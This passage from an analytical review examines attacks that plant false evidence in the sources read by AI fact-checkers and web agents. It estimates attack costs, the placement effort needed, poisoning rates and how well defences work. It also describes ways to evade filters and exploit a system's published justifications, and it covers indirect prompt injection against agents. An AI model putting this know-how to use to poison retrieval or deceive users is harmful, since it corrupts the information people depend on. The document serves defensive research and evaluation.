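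The true cost may be higher still. The model writes a new analysis, strategy and passage in each round, yet the reported output is 694 tokens for passages that took one round and only 740 for those that took four, so the figures may cover only the final round. If so, adding the earlier rounds and the failures brings the cost to about 7.3 cents per success.

Five separately written passages would cost roughly 14 to 37 cents in total if the attacker gave up on each after five rounds. A single passage that used all 50 permitted rounds could cost between 26 and 90 cents.

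The reported costs also seem to leave out preparation. Using a language model to check the stance of 50 short web passages would add about two cents per claim, and the attacker could reuse the results for all five planted texts.

Fact2Fiction doesn't report token counts or costs, but its description of the attack allows a rough estimate of the number of model calls. For a claim with ten sub-questions, the planner makes one call to write them, one to plan the false answers, ten to score the sub-questions' importance, and ten to predict search queries. The executor makes one more call for each planted text, so the total is 30 calls for eight texts and 88 for 66.

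Judging by the length of the published prompts, eight texts would use about 14,000 input tokens and 3,400 output tokens, and 66 texts would use about 21,000 and 6,000. Most of the input comes from the scoring step, because each of its ten calls repeats the justification and all the questions and answers.

The table compares the attacks at GPT-4o's rates. The PoisonedRAG estimate assumes about 100 input tokens and 50 output tokens per call.

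| Attack | Texts per claim | Language-model calls | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5 | 5–15 | about 1 cent or less |
| ADMIT, up to five rounds | 1 | 2–10, plus stance checks | 3–7 cents per successful passage |
| ADMIT, up to five rounds each | 5 | 10–50, plus stance checks | 14–37 cents for five successful passages |
| Fact2Fiction | 8 | 30 | 7 cents |
| Fact2Fiction | 66 | 88 | 11 cents |

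With Fact2Fiction, planting eight times as many texts raises the estimated cost by only about 60%, because the planning cost stays the same. The Fact2Fiction experiments used GPT-4o-mini, partly for its low cost, so they probably cost less than these estimates.

The size of the victim's collection doesn't affect what the attacker's models cost to build and run. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in a collection of nearly 2.7 million. Writing those five texts would have cost the same for a collection of 1,000. Getting them into the collection is a separate expense.

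Attacks on the wording of a claim also need repeated model calls. Ou and colleagues chose their surrogate partly because it was fast and moderately priced.

Training a specialised generator can reduce the cost per claim, but only in a very large campaign. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 ADMIT passages, which would cost about $160 to $440 at 2.7 to 7.3 cents each. Even if the fine-tuned model ran for free, the attacker would have to write another 6,000 passages with it to recover that sum, unless they had already used the first 6,000 in real attacks.

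## Getting altered evidence into the sources

An attacker who has every model described so far may still be unable to change the pages the victim reads. The access they need depends mainly on whether they want to hide a fact or assert a false one.

### Replacing text and adding text

Abdelnabi and Fritz tested four attacks with replace access and again with add access, which leaves the original text in place. The table gives KGAT's accuracy.

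| Attack | SUP, replace | SUP, add | REF, replace | REF, add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 89.0% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Hidden characters | 39.7% | 88.3% | 50.3% | 70.6% |
| Contextualized replace | 50.7% | 88.8% | 59.8% | 70.3% |
| Omitting paraphrase | 51.0% | 88.8% | 54.3% | 71.0% |
| Claim-aligned rewriting | – | – | 49.2% | 51.2% |

The first three attacks camouflage evidence, and they had almost no effect with add access. Hidden characters lowered KGAT's score on SUP claims by 49.3 points with replace access but only 0.7 points with add access. Claim-aligned rewriting, which plants false evidence, worked almost as well with add access, lowering KGAT's score on REF claims by 20 points, compared with 22 with replace access.

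The difference comes from what each edited sentence contains. Suppose the claim is that Fox 2000 Pictures released *Soul Food*, and the attacker adds a copy of the evidence in which the studio's name is unreadable. The original still matches the claim well, so the retriever finds it and the verifier receives the studio's name. The damaged copy does not contradict the claim. At most it takes one of the five places, which usually leaves room for the original.

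A planted sentence adds information that can lead the verifier to return SUP even when the genuine sentence is still present, for example by calling Telemundo an English-language network. Removing the genuine sentences gained the attacker only two more points, which is consistent with the suggestion that KGAT returns SUP when any of the evidence agrees with the claim.

Language models seem to give genuine evidence more weight than KGAT does, since ADMIT worked much better on SciFact once planted passages had pushed out the last genuine one. An attacker with add access can therefore get some of the benefit of replace access by planting enough text to crowd the genuine evidence out of the results. Abdelnabi and Fritz found that camouflaging needs replace access with current attacks and models, but they similarly suggest that future attacks might add text that outranks the relevant evidence.

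On Wikipedia, add access can mean creating a new page or adding a sentence to an existing one. Replace access is much harder to get when the evidence is in a newspaper or on a government website. Abdelnabi and Fritz expect an attacker who can't alter such a source to spread the false version elsewhere.

Planting's advantage over camouflaging grows when a fact appears in several places. Suppose three independent pages state it, and an attacker's edit to any one page has a 50% chance of lasting until the victim reads it. Camouflaging works fully only if all three edits last, which happens one time in eight. If one planted sentence is enough, planting works when at least one edit lasts, which happens seven times in eight. The 50% is invented, but planting's advantage grows with the number of pages for any chance between 0% and 100%.

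### How many edits an attacker needs

Hiding only the top-ranked sentence did about three quarters as much damage as hiding all five. Planting evidence followed a similar pattern. Adding one rewritten sentence per claim lowered KGAT's accuracy on REF claims from 71.2% to 44%. The full attack, which adds two, lowered it to 38.4%, so the first sentence accounted for more than four fifths of the drop. With AdvAdd, which uses whole generated articles, accuracy on NEI claims was 19.5% after planting one sentence and 15.5% after the full attack.

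One sentence has this much effect partly because FEVER claims have so little evidence. Agentic fact-checkers collect more, so misleading them takes more text. A study by He and colleagues measured how often Fact2Fiction reversed a correct verdict with different numbers of planted texts.

| Planted texts per claim | DEFAME | InFact |
|---|---|---|
| about 8 | 42.4% | 46.0% |
| about 16 | 52.0% | 54.5% |
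| about 33 | 58.4% | 56.6% |
| about 66 | 63.6% | 59.9% |

Each additional text soon helps the attacker less. On InFact, the first eight texts reversed 46% of verdicts, and the next 58 added only 14 percentage points. Writing those 58 texts costs a few cents, but placing them could cost more, so an attacker with limited access would probably stop early. Counting only complete reversals also understates the harm. With eight texts, DEFAME returned some kind of wrong verdict on 55.8% of the claims and InFact on 65.3%.

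These counts are per claim. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ADMIT targets claims one at a time, so an attack on 100 claims with five passages each requires 500 placements.

### What a poisoning rate measures

Attack papers often report a poisoning rate instead of a count. ADMIT's headline rate is 0.93 in a million, while Fact2Fiction's are 1% and 8%. These rates have very different denominators, so the roughly ten-thousand-fold gap between ADMIT's rate and Fact2Fiction's lower one doesn't mean that ADMIT needs that much less planted text.

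Wu and colleagues divide the passages planted for one claim by every passage in the collection. FEVER's has 5,416,568:

5 / 5,416,568 ≈ 0.92 in a million

(Their abstract gives 0.93.) He and colleagues divide by the texts gathered in advance for a single claim. AVeriTeC supplies a separate small collection for each claim, built from Google results, with an average of 823.4 texts in these experiments:

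1% × 823.4 ≈ 8 texts

8% × 823.4 ≈ 66 texts

The table puts both on the same scale.

| Attack and collection | Texts in the collection | Planted per claim | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADMIT, FEVER | 5,416,568 | 5 | 0.92 |
| ADMIT, HealthVer | 6,961 | 5 | 718 |
| ADMIT, SciFact | 5,183 | 5 | 965 |
| Fact2Fiction, 1% | about 823 | about 8 | 10,000 |
| Fact2Fiction, 8% | about 823 | about 66 | 80,000 |

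The difference between five planted texts and about eight is small. In a collection the size of AVeriTeC's, the five passages Wu and colleagues planted would have been a rate of 0.6%.

ADMIT's headline poisoning rate applies to only two of its four datasets, FEVER and Climate-FEVER, which share a corpus size. The 86% success rate quoted beside it is an average over all four, including SciFact and HealthVer, where the poisoning rate was hundreds of times higher even though the attacker did the same amount of work.

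Most of a collection is irrelevant to any one claim, so an attack that succeeds at a low poisoning rate doesn't show that a little false text can corrupt the whole collection. Adding a million pages about football to FEVER's collection would lower the rate without making a claim about vaccines any safer. The verdict depends more on how much of the *retrieved* text is planted and whether the genuine text retrieved with it settles the claim.

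Neither denominator measures how hard it is for an attacker to place a text. He et al. insert their texts directly into the collection that Google has already supplied. A real attacker would first have to publish eight pages that Google returns for the victim's searches, or get text onto pages it already returns.

### From a copied collection to a live source

The published attacks on evidence changed copies. Du and colleagues, Abdelnabi and Fritz, Zou and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and He and colleagues all put false text into collections under their own control, where nobody could delete it. A live attack would have to pass more steps:

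P(success) = P(text stays up) × P(search returns it) × P(verdict changes)

Each probability assumes that the previous step has succeeded. The experiments set the first to one and measure the second only on a fixed collection with a known type of retriever. One ADMIT passage among ten reversed 44% of GPT-4o's verdicts on FEVER. If only one such passage in five stayed up long enough, and a real search engine returned half of those, the rate would be 4.4%. Both fractions are invented, because none of these studies measured them on a live, moderated source. They also didn't measure how many accounts or websites an attacker would need, or how long a changed verdict would last.

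Moderation affects whether altered evidence gets into the sources. Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that some of their edits, such as paraphrases that add nothing false, could get past Wikipedia's administrators, but they say this is hard to measure "without actual edits". Hidden characters may be easier to catch than they appear, because editors can see in Wikipedia's public history of changes that someone has altered a sentence, even if it looks the same as before. A paraphrase that drops a birth name, however, may look like ordinary tidying.

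The importance of how long an edit survives depends on whether the victim system reads a saved copy of the source or the live page. A monthly copy of Wikipedia has about a 7% chance (2/30) of including an edit that lasts two days at a random point in the month. If the copy does include the edit, a system that works from it may keep using the false text for a month after editors have removed it from the site. A system that searches the live page can read the edit at any time during those two days, but not afterwards.

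Search ranking is harder to model. Writing a passage to match a guessed query can raise its rank in the retrievers used in the experiments. But web search engines also use signals that the attacker's text can't supply, such as links from other sites, and a new page may never appear in the results however well it matches the query.

Altered evidence can also falsely invoke a reputable source. One ADMIT passage begins with the name of Reuters and states that Paramount digitally placed Leonardo DiCaprio's likeness on another actor throughout *The Wolf of Wall Street*. In the experiment, the verifier receives only the text, with nothing to show that Reuters never published it. On the web, a system that checked the page's address could see that it wasn't a Reuters page. Wu and colleagues list the missing source information as a limitation, since real fact-checkers also use the publisher and date.

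### When moderation fails

Abdelnabi and Fritz note that joke vandalism on Wikipedia is easy to detect, but some manipulative edits have survived for several years. They also cite an organised disinformation campaign on the Croatian Wikipedia, which they associate with far-right groups and which went on for almost a decade. Text that stays up that long would be included in every copy of the site made in the meantime.

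These cases show that the first term in the formula can be close to one in some places, but they don't show its usual value, because hoaxes that lasted for years are more likely to be remembered and studied than edits reversed within minutes. The Croatian affair also required sustained control by an organised group, which a fine-tuned T5 doesn't provide.

False material can also enter Wikipedia as a citation. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes a search of Wikipedia for links to the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. Most of the links led to a Crimean news site that DFRLab had identified as the network's first version. Some were in small language editions, including 28 in Bashkir and 25 in Tatar. A fact-checker that trusts Wikipedia might then accept a statement supported only by a site it would otherwise reject.

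### The Pravda network and chatbots

Chatbots that search the web are the closest public equivalent to the systems in these experiments, and people use them to check claims. Researchers have disagreed since early 2025 about whether the Pravda network has influenced these chatbots.

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) describe a Russian network that publishes mainly to affect AI models, with human readers a secondary concern, and they say it has succeeded. Their report for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, is titled *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* and puts the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* puts its size at 150 domains.

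They tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. They asked about each story in three styles, called innocent, leading and malign, which produced 450 answers, according to a copy of the full report in the AI Incident Database. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real response in 18.22%.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot from Manchester and four from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four did both.

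The questions probably explain part of the gap between 33% and 5%. Two of NewsGuard's three prompt styles push the chatbot towards the false story, and three of the 13 prompts in the later study concern claims that major news outlets had widely debunked. The studies also tested different sets of chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues add that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or coding scheme, and accuse it of counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. Outsiders can't tell how many answers this affects without the coding scheme.

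Their own explanation is the data void, a topic on which searches find little reliable material. The chatbot then relies on whatever exists, which may be a Pravda page. The pattern of citations supports this:

| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Five taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five on very specific claims in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

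Alyukov and colleagues treat this as evidence against "LLM grooming", the deliberate seeding of false text for language models to absorb. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda citations would appear across all types of prompt. That doesn't seem right for chatbots that search the web. A Pravda page is most likely to appear where it has few competitors, whatever its publisher intended, so deliberate seeding and accidental exposure would leave much the same pattern. Ridl, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, also argues that the two studies are compatible, because propaganda does best where reliable information is scarce.

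The stronger argument against a targeted campaign is that the network mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, whereas an attacker aiming at data voids would concentrate on obscure topics. Alyukov and colleagues accept that they can't rule out such targeting. Even the researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" were cautious about motive, writing only of "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

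Neither study shows that Pravda pages caused the false answers. In the academic study, 17 of the 21 false answers cited no Pravda site. Judging from the study's percentages, Gemini gave 14 of the 21, yet nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. The false answers may have come from other websites, training data or fabrication by the model, and data voids don't obviously explain them any better than grooming does. Measuring the network's effect would require running the same chatbot with and without the network's pages. The laboratory attacks make this comparison, but outside auditors of a commercial chatbot usually can't.

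The study's sample is also effectively smaller than 416 answers, because repeated runs of a prompt on the same chatbot usually agreed. The average differences between runs were 3–4% for three of the chatbots and 17% for Gemini, so the study is mostly a test of 13 questions on four chatbots.

Citations matter even when the chatbot rejects the claim. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting a false claim, about a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) counted citations of Russian state-attributed sources in five languages. This count measures how often such sources reach users, but not how often chatbots endorse their claims.

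The lesson about data voids matters more to an attacker than the dispute over intent, and it agrees with ADMIT's results on FEVER, where the attack succeeded most often on claims with little evidence either way. An attacker can also help create the appearance of coverage. Lawfare describes how false stories spread through fringe outlets, which repeat the same specific terms, until AI systems pick up the stories and summarise them.

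But few people ask about obscure topics, and a false story that gets attention also attracts fact-checkers. In November 2025, a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025) described retrying two of NewsGuard's prompts, which concerned false stories that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump and that Volodymyr Zelenskyy had banned Truth Social. ChatGPT and Copilot called both stories false and linked to fact-checks. The writer calls the test anecdotal, and the chatbots may have improved, but by then a search could also find published rebuttals of both stories.

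## Defences and what they force an attacker to add

A defence that doesn't stop an attack can still be useful if it forces the attacker to get another model, more text or access to a better-guarded source. Researchers have published few defences for fact-checking. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues counted 53 attacks and found defences for only 13 of them: ten of the 38 attacks on claims, two of the 13 on evidence, and one of the two that use misleading claim-evidence pairs.

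The count includes partial defences. One of the 13 attacks is Thorne and Vlachos's rule-based rewriting of claims, which a method called CLEVER defends against. CLEVER trains one model on the claim alone and another on the claim with its evidence, then subtracts the first model's output from the second's so that familiar phrasing has less influence on the verdict. This raised a BERT verifier's accuracy on adversarial SUP and REF claims by about ten points. The survey also lists an attack that requires reasoning about dates across several pages as having a defence, but later includes it among the unsolved attacks.

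Counting also gives every attack equal weight. Eight of the listed defences target the same attack, which exploits the link in FEVER between phrases such as "did not" and the REF label. Only two attacks on evidence have a listed defence. One adds irrelevant search results, and the other deletes phrases from true evidence. None of the listed defences addresses planted falsehoods, Fact2Fiction, or the attacks by Abdelnabi and Fritz. But the list covers only defences built for fact-checking, so it omits general filters for retrieval systems, one of which works fairly well against Fact2Fiction.

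### Undoing invisible edits

Hidden-character edits should be the easiest to reverse, because the text on the screen is still correct. A program can convert look-alike characters with a table and remove invisible ones, although a poorly designed table would also damage genuine Cyrillic names. Deletion codes need more care because they hide a neighbouring character, so a program that removes only the code brings back a letter that no reader saw.

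Turning the text into an image and reading it back with optical character recognition (OCR) avoids that problem, because the software works from what a reader would see. Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest using OCR or language models that take images of text as input, but they tested neither.

If the cleaning works, an attacker who wants to hide evidence has to change visible words. With five hidden changes per sentence, the best attack lowered KGAT's accuracy on SUP claims to about 38%. The best visible attacks worded by off-the-shelf models lowered it to about 51%, and replacement sentences from a fine-tuned GPT-2 lowered it to about 30%. Cleaning therefore forces the attacker either to accept about 13 points less damage or to use an extra trained model, and human editors can see the edits in both cases.

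Software can't easily restore a word that an attacker has replaced. Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest that systems could warn users about probable tampering instead, and that researchers should study whether such warnings help.

### Independent sources

Camouflaging mostly fails when the original evidence stays in the collection. Abdelnabi and Fritz therefore recommend that fact-checkers use several independent sources. An attacker would then need access to replace the evidence in every source that states the fact, and can't get that access by building a model. They didn't test this defence.

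Many websites may provide only a few independent sources. Ten news sites may carry the same agency report, and many pages copy Wikipedia. An attacker who changes the original before the others copy it needs access to only one source. More sources also give an attacker more places to plant a falsehood, so a system that searches widely needs some way to handle sources that disagree.

### Filters for planted text

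The simplest filters look for text that seems unnatural. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigns to each token wᵢ given the tokens before it. Garbled text has high perplexity, so a filter can discard passages above some threshold.

Wu and colleagues tested this by mixing one ADMIT passage with nine genuine ones for each of 100 claims per dataset. The filter did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.23 (chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1). It flagged over 60% of the genuine passages and less than 20% of the planted ones.

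Perplexity could help detect the attack by Wu and colleagues, despite their conclusion that it can't, because their detector is wrong consistently enough to be useful when reversed. Discarding the passages with low perplexity instead of high perplexity would give an AUC of 0.77. At the same threshold, it would remove more than 80% of the planted passages and less than 40% of the genuine ones, so the two kinds of text differ measurably. However, losing three of nine genuine passages to catch one false one may not be worthwhile, and an attacker could probably evade the filter by having the generator write less smoothly.

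Wu and colleagues and He and colleagues both say they calculated perplexity with cl100k_base, which leaves some doubt about their measurements. cl100k_base is a tokenizer, so it splits text into tokens but doesn't assign them probabilities, and neither paper names the language model that did. He and colleagues found that the perplexities of genuine texts overlapped substantially with those of Fact2Fiction's texts.

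Two other filters did no better against ADMIT. One compares the word sequences that passages share to find any passage that doesn't fit with the rest. Planted passages resembled one another about as much as genuine ones did, probably because ADMIT reads genuine evidence before it writes. The other was FakeWatch, a classifier trained on real and fake news. Wu and colleagues gave it 500 planted and 500 genuine passages from each dataset, and it labelled nearly all the planted ones as real. An attacker who already uses a capable language model doesn't need to add anything to get past these filters.

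In tests by He and colleagues on AVeriTeC claims, a filter based on similarity had more effect. The filter is part of TrustRAG, a defence that Zhou and colleagues published in 2025. To catch planted texts that are too alike, it converts the results of each search to embeddings, sorts them into two clusters and removes a cluster whose members lie unusually close together. The table shows attack success rates (ASR) with about eight planted texts per claim, and includes the test with reworded claims for comparison.

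| Victim and attack | No defence | Reworded claim | Cluster filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME, PoisonedRAG | 33.5% | 34.2% | 10.0% |
| DEFAME, Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 39.4% | 26.0% |
| InFact, PoisonedRAG | 35.8% | 35.4% | 13.9% |
| InFact, Fact2Fiction | 46.0% | 39.4% | 26.6% |

He et al. describe current defences as ineffective against Fact2Fiction. That seems too strong, since the cluster filter cut the attack's success by about 40%, compared with 60% to 70% for PoisonedRAG. Fact2Fiction probably held up better because its texts answer different sub-questions and are therefore less alike. In effect, the filter makes an attacker add a planning step, which takes a few more calls to a language model.

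The filter may also cause errors. After filtering, only 13.4% of the evidence DEFAME retrieved under the PoisonedRAG attack was planted, and 10.0% of verdicts were reversed, but 35.3% were wrong in some way. The method divides every set of results into two clusters, even when none are planted, and genuine reports of the same event can be very similar. He and colleagues don't report the filtered systems' accuracy without an attack.

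They also tested the filter only at the lowest of their four main poisoning rates. At the highest rate, 95.1% of the evidence DEFAME retrieved was planted, so both clusters would often consist mainly of false text.

Neither team let the attacker adapt to any of these defences. An attacker who knew about the cluster filter could use a public embedding model to measure the similarity of their own texts before planting them. This would add a surrogate retriever to attacks that had not needed one.

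### Weighing conflicting evidence

A system can also keep all the evidence and try to resolve disagreements within it. Abdelnabi and Fritz propose grouping evidence by its stance on the claim, then comparing the groups by source, plausibility and consistency. They also recommend training verifiers on collections that contain some false evidence. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir tried something similar in 2026, but tested the result only on clean evidence.

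Wu and colleagues tested three ways of combining evidence. In passage voting, the language model gives a verdict on each retrieved passage separately, and the majority wins. Group voting first sorts the passages into three groups by similarity, and each group gets one vote. In consolidate-then-select, the model writes a passage from memory, sorts it and the retrieved passages into groups, and gives an answer and a confidence score for each group. The answer with the highest score wins.

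The table shows ADMIT's success rate. The figures without a defence match those for GPT-4o with five planted passages among ten.

| Dataset | No defence | Passage voting | Group voting | Consolidate-then-select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 63% | 93% | 54% | 33% |
| HealthVer | 59% | 78% | 43% | 47% |
| SciFact | 82% | 98% | 52% | 62% |
| Climate-FEVER | 67% | 87% | 48% | 43% |

Passage voting helped the attacker because a planted passage states the desired verdict plainly, while many genuine passages are only loosely relevant. If five planted passages vote SUP, two genuine ones vote REF and three vote NEI, SUP wins, although a model processing all ten together might have identified the two REF passages as decisive.

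Grouping reduces this advantage because several similar passages may share a single vote. Group voting lowered the attack's average success rate from 68% to 49%, and consolidate-then-select lowered it to 46%. Consolidate-then-select nearly halved the success rate on FEVER but cut it by only a fifth to a quarter on HealthVer and SciFact. The passages GPT-4o writes from memory are probably more accurate about famous people and films than about medical findings, so they help more on FEVER.

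Grouping makes extra copies of one story less useful to an attacker, who would need texts different enough to fall into several groups. That takes more varied writing but no new model. Again, the attacker didn't adapt to the defence, and Wu and colleagues don't report accuracy on unattacked claims. They present these methods as part of the reranking stage but didn't test an ordinary reranker separately.

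Another possible defence against ADMIT is a ReAct agent, which rewords its searches as it works. The planted passages still reached the agents at least 99% of the time. With one planted passage per claim, ADMIT succeeded on 37% to 65% of claims against the agents, depending on the dataset, compared with 21% to 48% against GPT-4o reading ten passages without an agent. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because the agents searched collections that contained planted text for all 100 claims at once, but the results give no sign that searching in steps makes a system safer.

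The verifier in the ADMIT tests had no information about the source of each passage, which would give a system a better basis for choosing between conflicting passages. If a system checked who published a text, the attacker would have to get the text onto a trusted site. A better generator wouldn't help with that, though the attacker could still use a reputable site that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia.

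### Checking the rest of a suspicious text

Generated evidence often contains invented details, such as the three conflicting release dates that GPT-2 gave for *Soul Food*. Abdelnabi and Fritz propose using such mistakes in "circular fact-checking". The system would extract the other statements in a piece of evidence, check each one, and combine the results to judge whether the text is plausible. For *Soul Food*, it would look up the release date, find 1997, and flag all three sentences as suspect.

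Nobody has tested this defence on their attacks. If five retrieved sentences each contained three side details, it would require 15 more checks for one claim. Genuine pages contain mistakes too, so a single wrong date couldn't be enough to reject a source.

The method should work best against evidence written from scratch. Claim-aligned rewriting starts from a real sentence and keeps many of its true details, so it would leave fewer errors to find. An attacker who writes from the claim alone might therefore have to add a retriever or a web search to collect true details first. Planning the false answers together, as Fact2Fiction does, wouldn't be enough, because planted texts that agree with each other can still fail a check against a reliable outside source.

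### Withholding the justification

He et al. describe a trade-off between transparency and security, and report that Fact2Fiction gains up to 12.4 percentage points from the justifications. A service could publish only its verdicts, shorten the justifications or delay them, but the experiments tested none of these measures.

The results still suggest that withholding the justification would give only limited protection. PoisonedRAG reversed about a third of verdicts without using the justification, and Fact2Fiction depended less on the justification when it could plant more texts. Withholding it therefore seems to help most against an attacker who can plant only a few texts.

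An attacker could also get a justification elsewhere. The code for DEFAME and InFact is public, so anyone can run a copy on the same claim and read its reasoning. For a private system, the attacker would need a surrogate for the whole fact-checker, and the surrogate might follow different evidence. Some services require no surrogate because anyone can ask them to check a claim. He et al. give the example of bots on X, such as Grok.

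Delaying the justification would matter most as a defence when the target is urgent, such as a claim in a presidential debate, but that is also when readers most need the justification. They are best placed to catch successful attacks, and without it they would miss some. They couldn't see which sources the system used or notice when its reasoning contradicts its verdict, as happened when o1-mini rejected the true claim about Florida's coastline.

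### Attacks by content

AI agents that search the web for other purposes can also retrieve planted text. Much of the work on protecting them concerns indirect prompt injection, in which a web page contains a hidden command for the agent. Schlichtkrull (2025) argues in *Attacks by Content* that an attacker doesn't need a command and can plant false claims instead.

A website that sells airline tickets could try to manipulate AI agents with hidden instructions or false claims. A filter for hidden instructions might catch text that tells agents to ignore cheaper competitors. A false promise to refund 90% of the price contains no instruction to detect, but an agent looking for the cheapest ticket may still buy there because of it. The agent can't tell from the wording whether the promise is true, so it has to look for evidence elsewhere. Schlichtkrull concludes that agents need automated fact-checking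 as a security measure.

Tests by Wu and colleagues support the first part of this argument. With one planted passage per FEVER claim, a hidden instruction reversed 6% of GPT-4o's verdicts, while an ADMIT passage reversed 44%. Even a perfect filter for instructions would not have affected the ADMIT attack.

Schlichtkrull proposes that an agent choose which claims are worth checking, retrieve evidence, assess the sources, decide what to believe and explain the decision. Explaining decisions conflicts with withholding justifications as a defence. Schlichtkrull cites research in which people relied less on an AI system's mistakes when it gave explanations they could easily understand.

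To test the idea, Schlichtkrull gave 19 language models 60 invented scenarios in which a search had returned a misleading document. The models had to decide whether to include the document in a summary for the user. In some runs they also received a sentence refuting the document, a critical note about its source, or both. The averages here are simple means across the models.

| Help given to the model | Misleading documents passed on, average | Range across models |
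|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 62–98% |
| Refuting sentence | 39% | 3–77% |
| Note about the source | 15% | 0–50% |
| Both | 5% | 0–32% |

The source note helped more than the refutation, which supports giving verifiers information about publishers. But Schlichtkrull wrote both for each scenario, so the experiment measures whether a model acts on a correct warning, not whether a fact-checker could produce one. All 60 documents were also misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

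A real fact-checker would have to find its evidence on the same web as the agent. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that attackers can poison that evidence, and that even without an attack the best systems judge only 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly. The Fact2Fiction results give an idea of the combined effect. With about eight planted texts per claim, only about 95 of InFact's 274 correct verdicts and about 119 of DEFAME's 269 stayed correct.

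Adding a fact-checker to an agent would make an attack harder, mainly because the attacker would have to place more text. Besides the original page, they would need several others that answer the fact-checker's searches, though they could write all of them with the same generator.

The fact-checker would be safer if it also consulted a source that the attacker can't easily write to. Schlichtkrull recommends databases of published fact-checks, since false claims are often repeated. An attacker would then have to get a false entry into the database or disguise the claim so that the search misses it.

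A fact-checker's sources have no entries for new claims. In the experiment, 18 of the 19 unaided models passed on every fraudulent charity appeal. People give the most right after a disaster, when there may be little reliable information about a new charity. An attacker who moves quickly enough may not have to poison the sources, because nothing in them contradicts the appeal yet.
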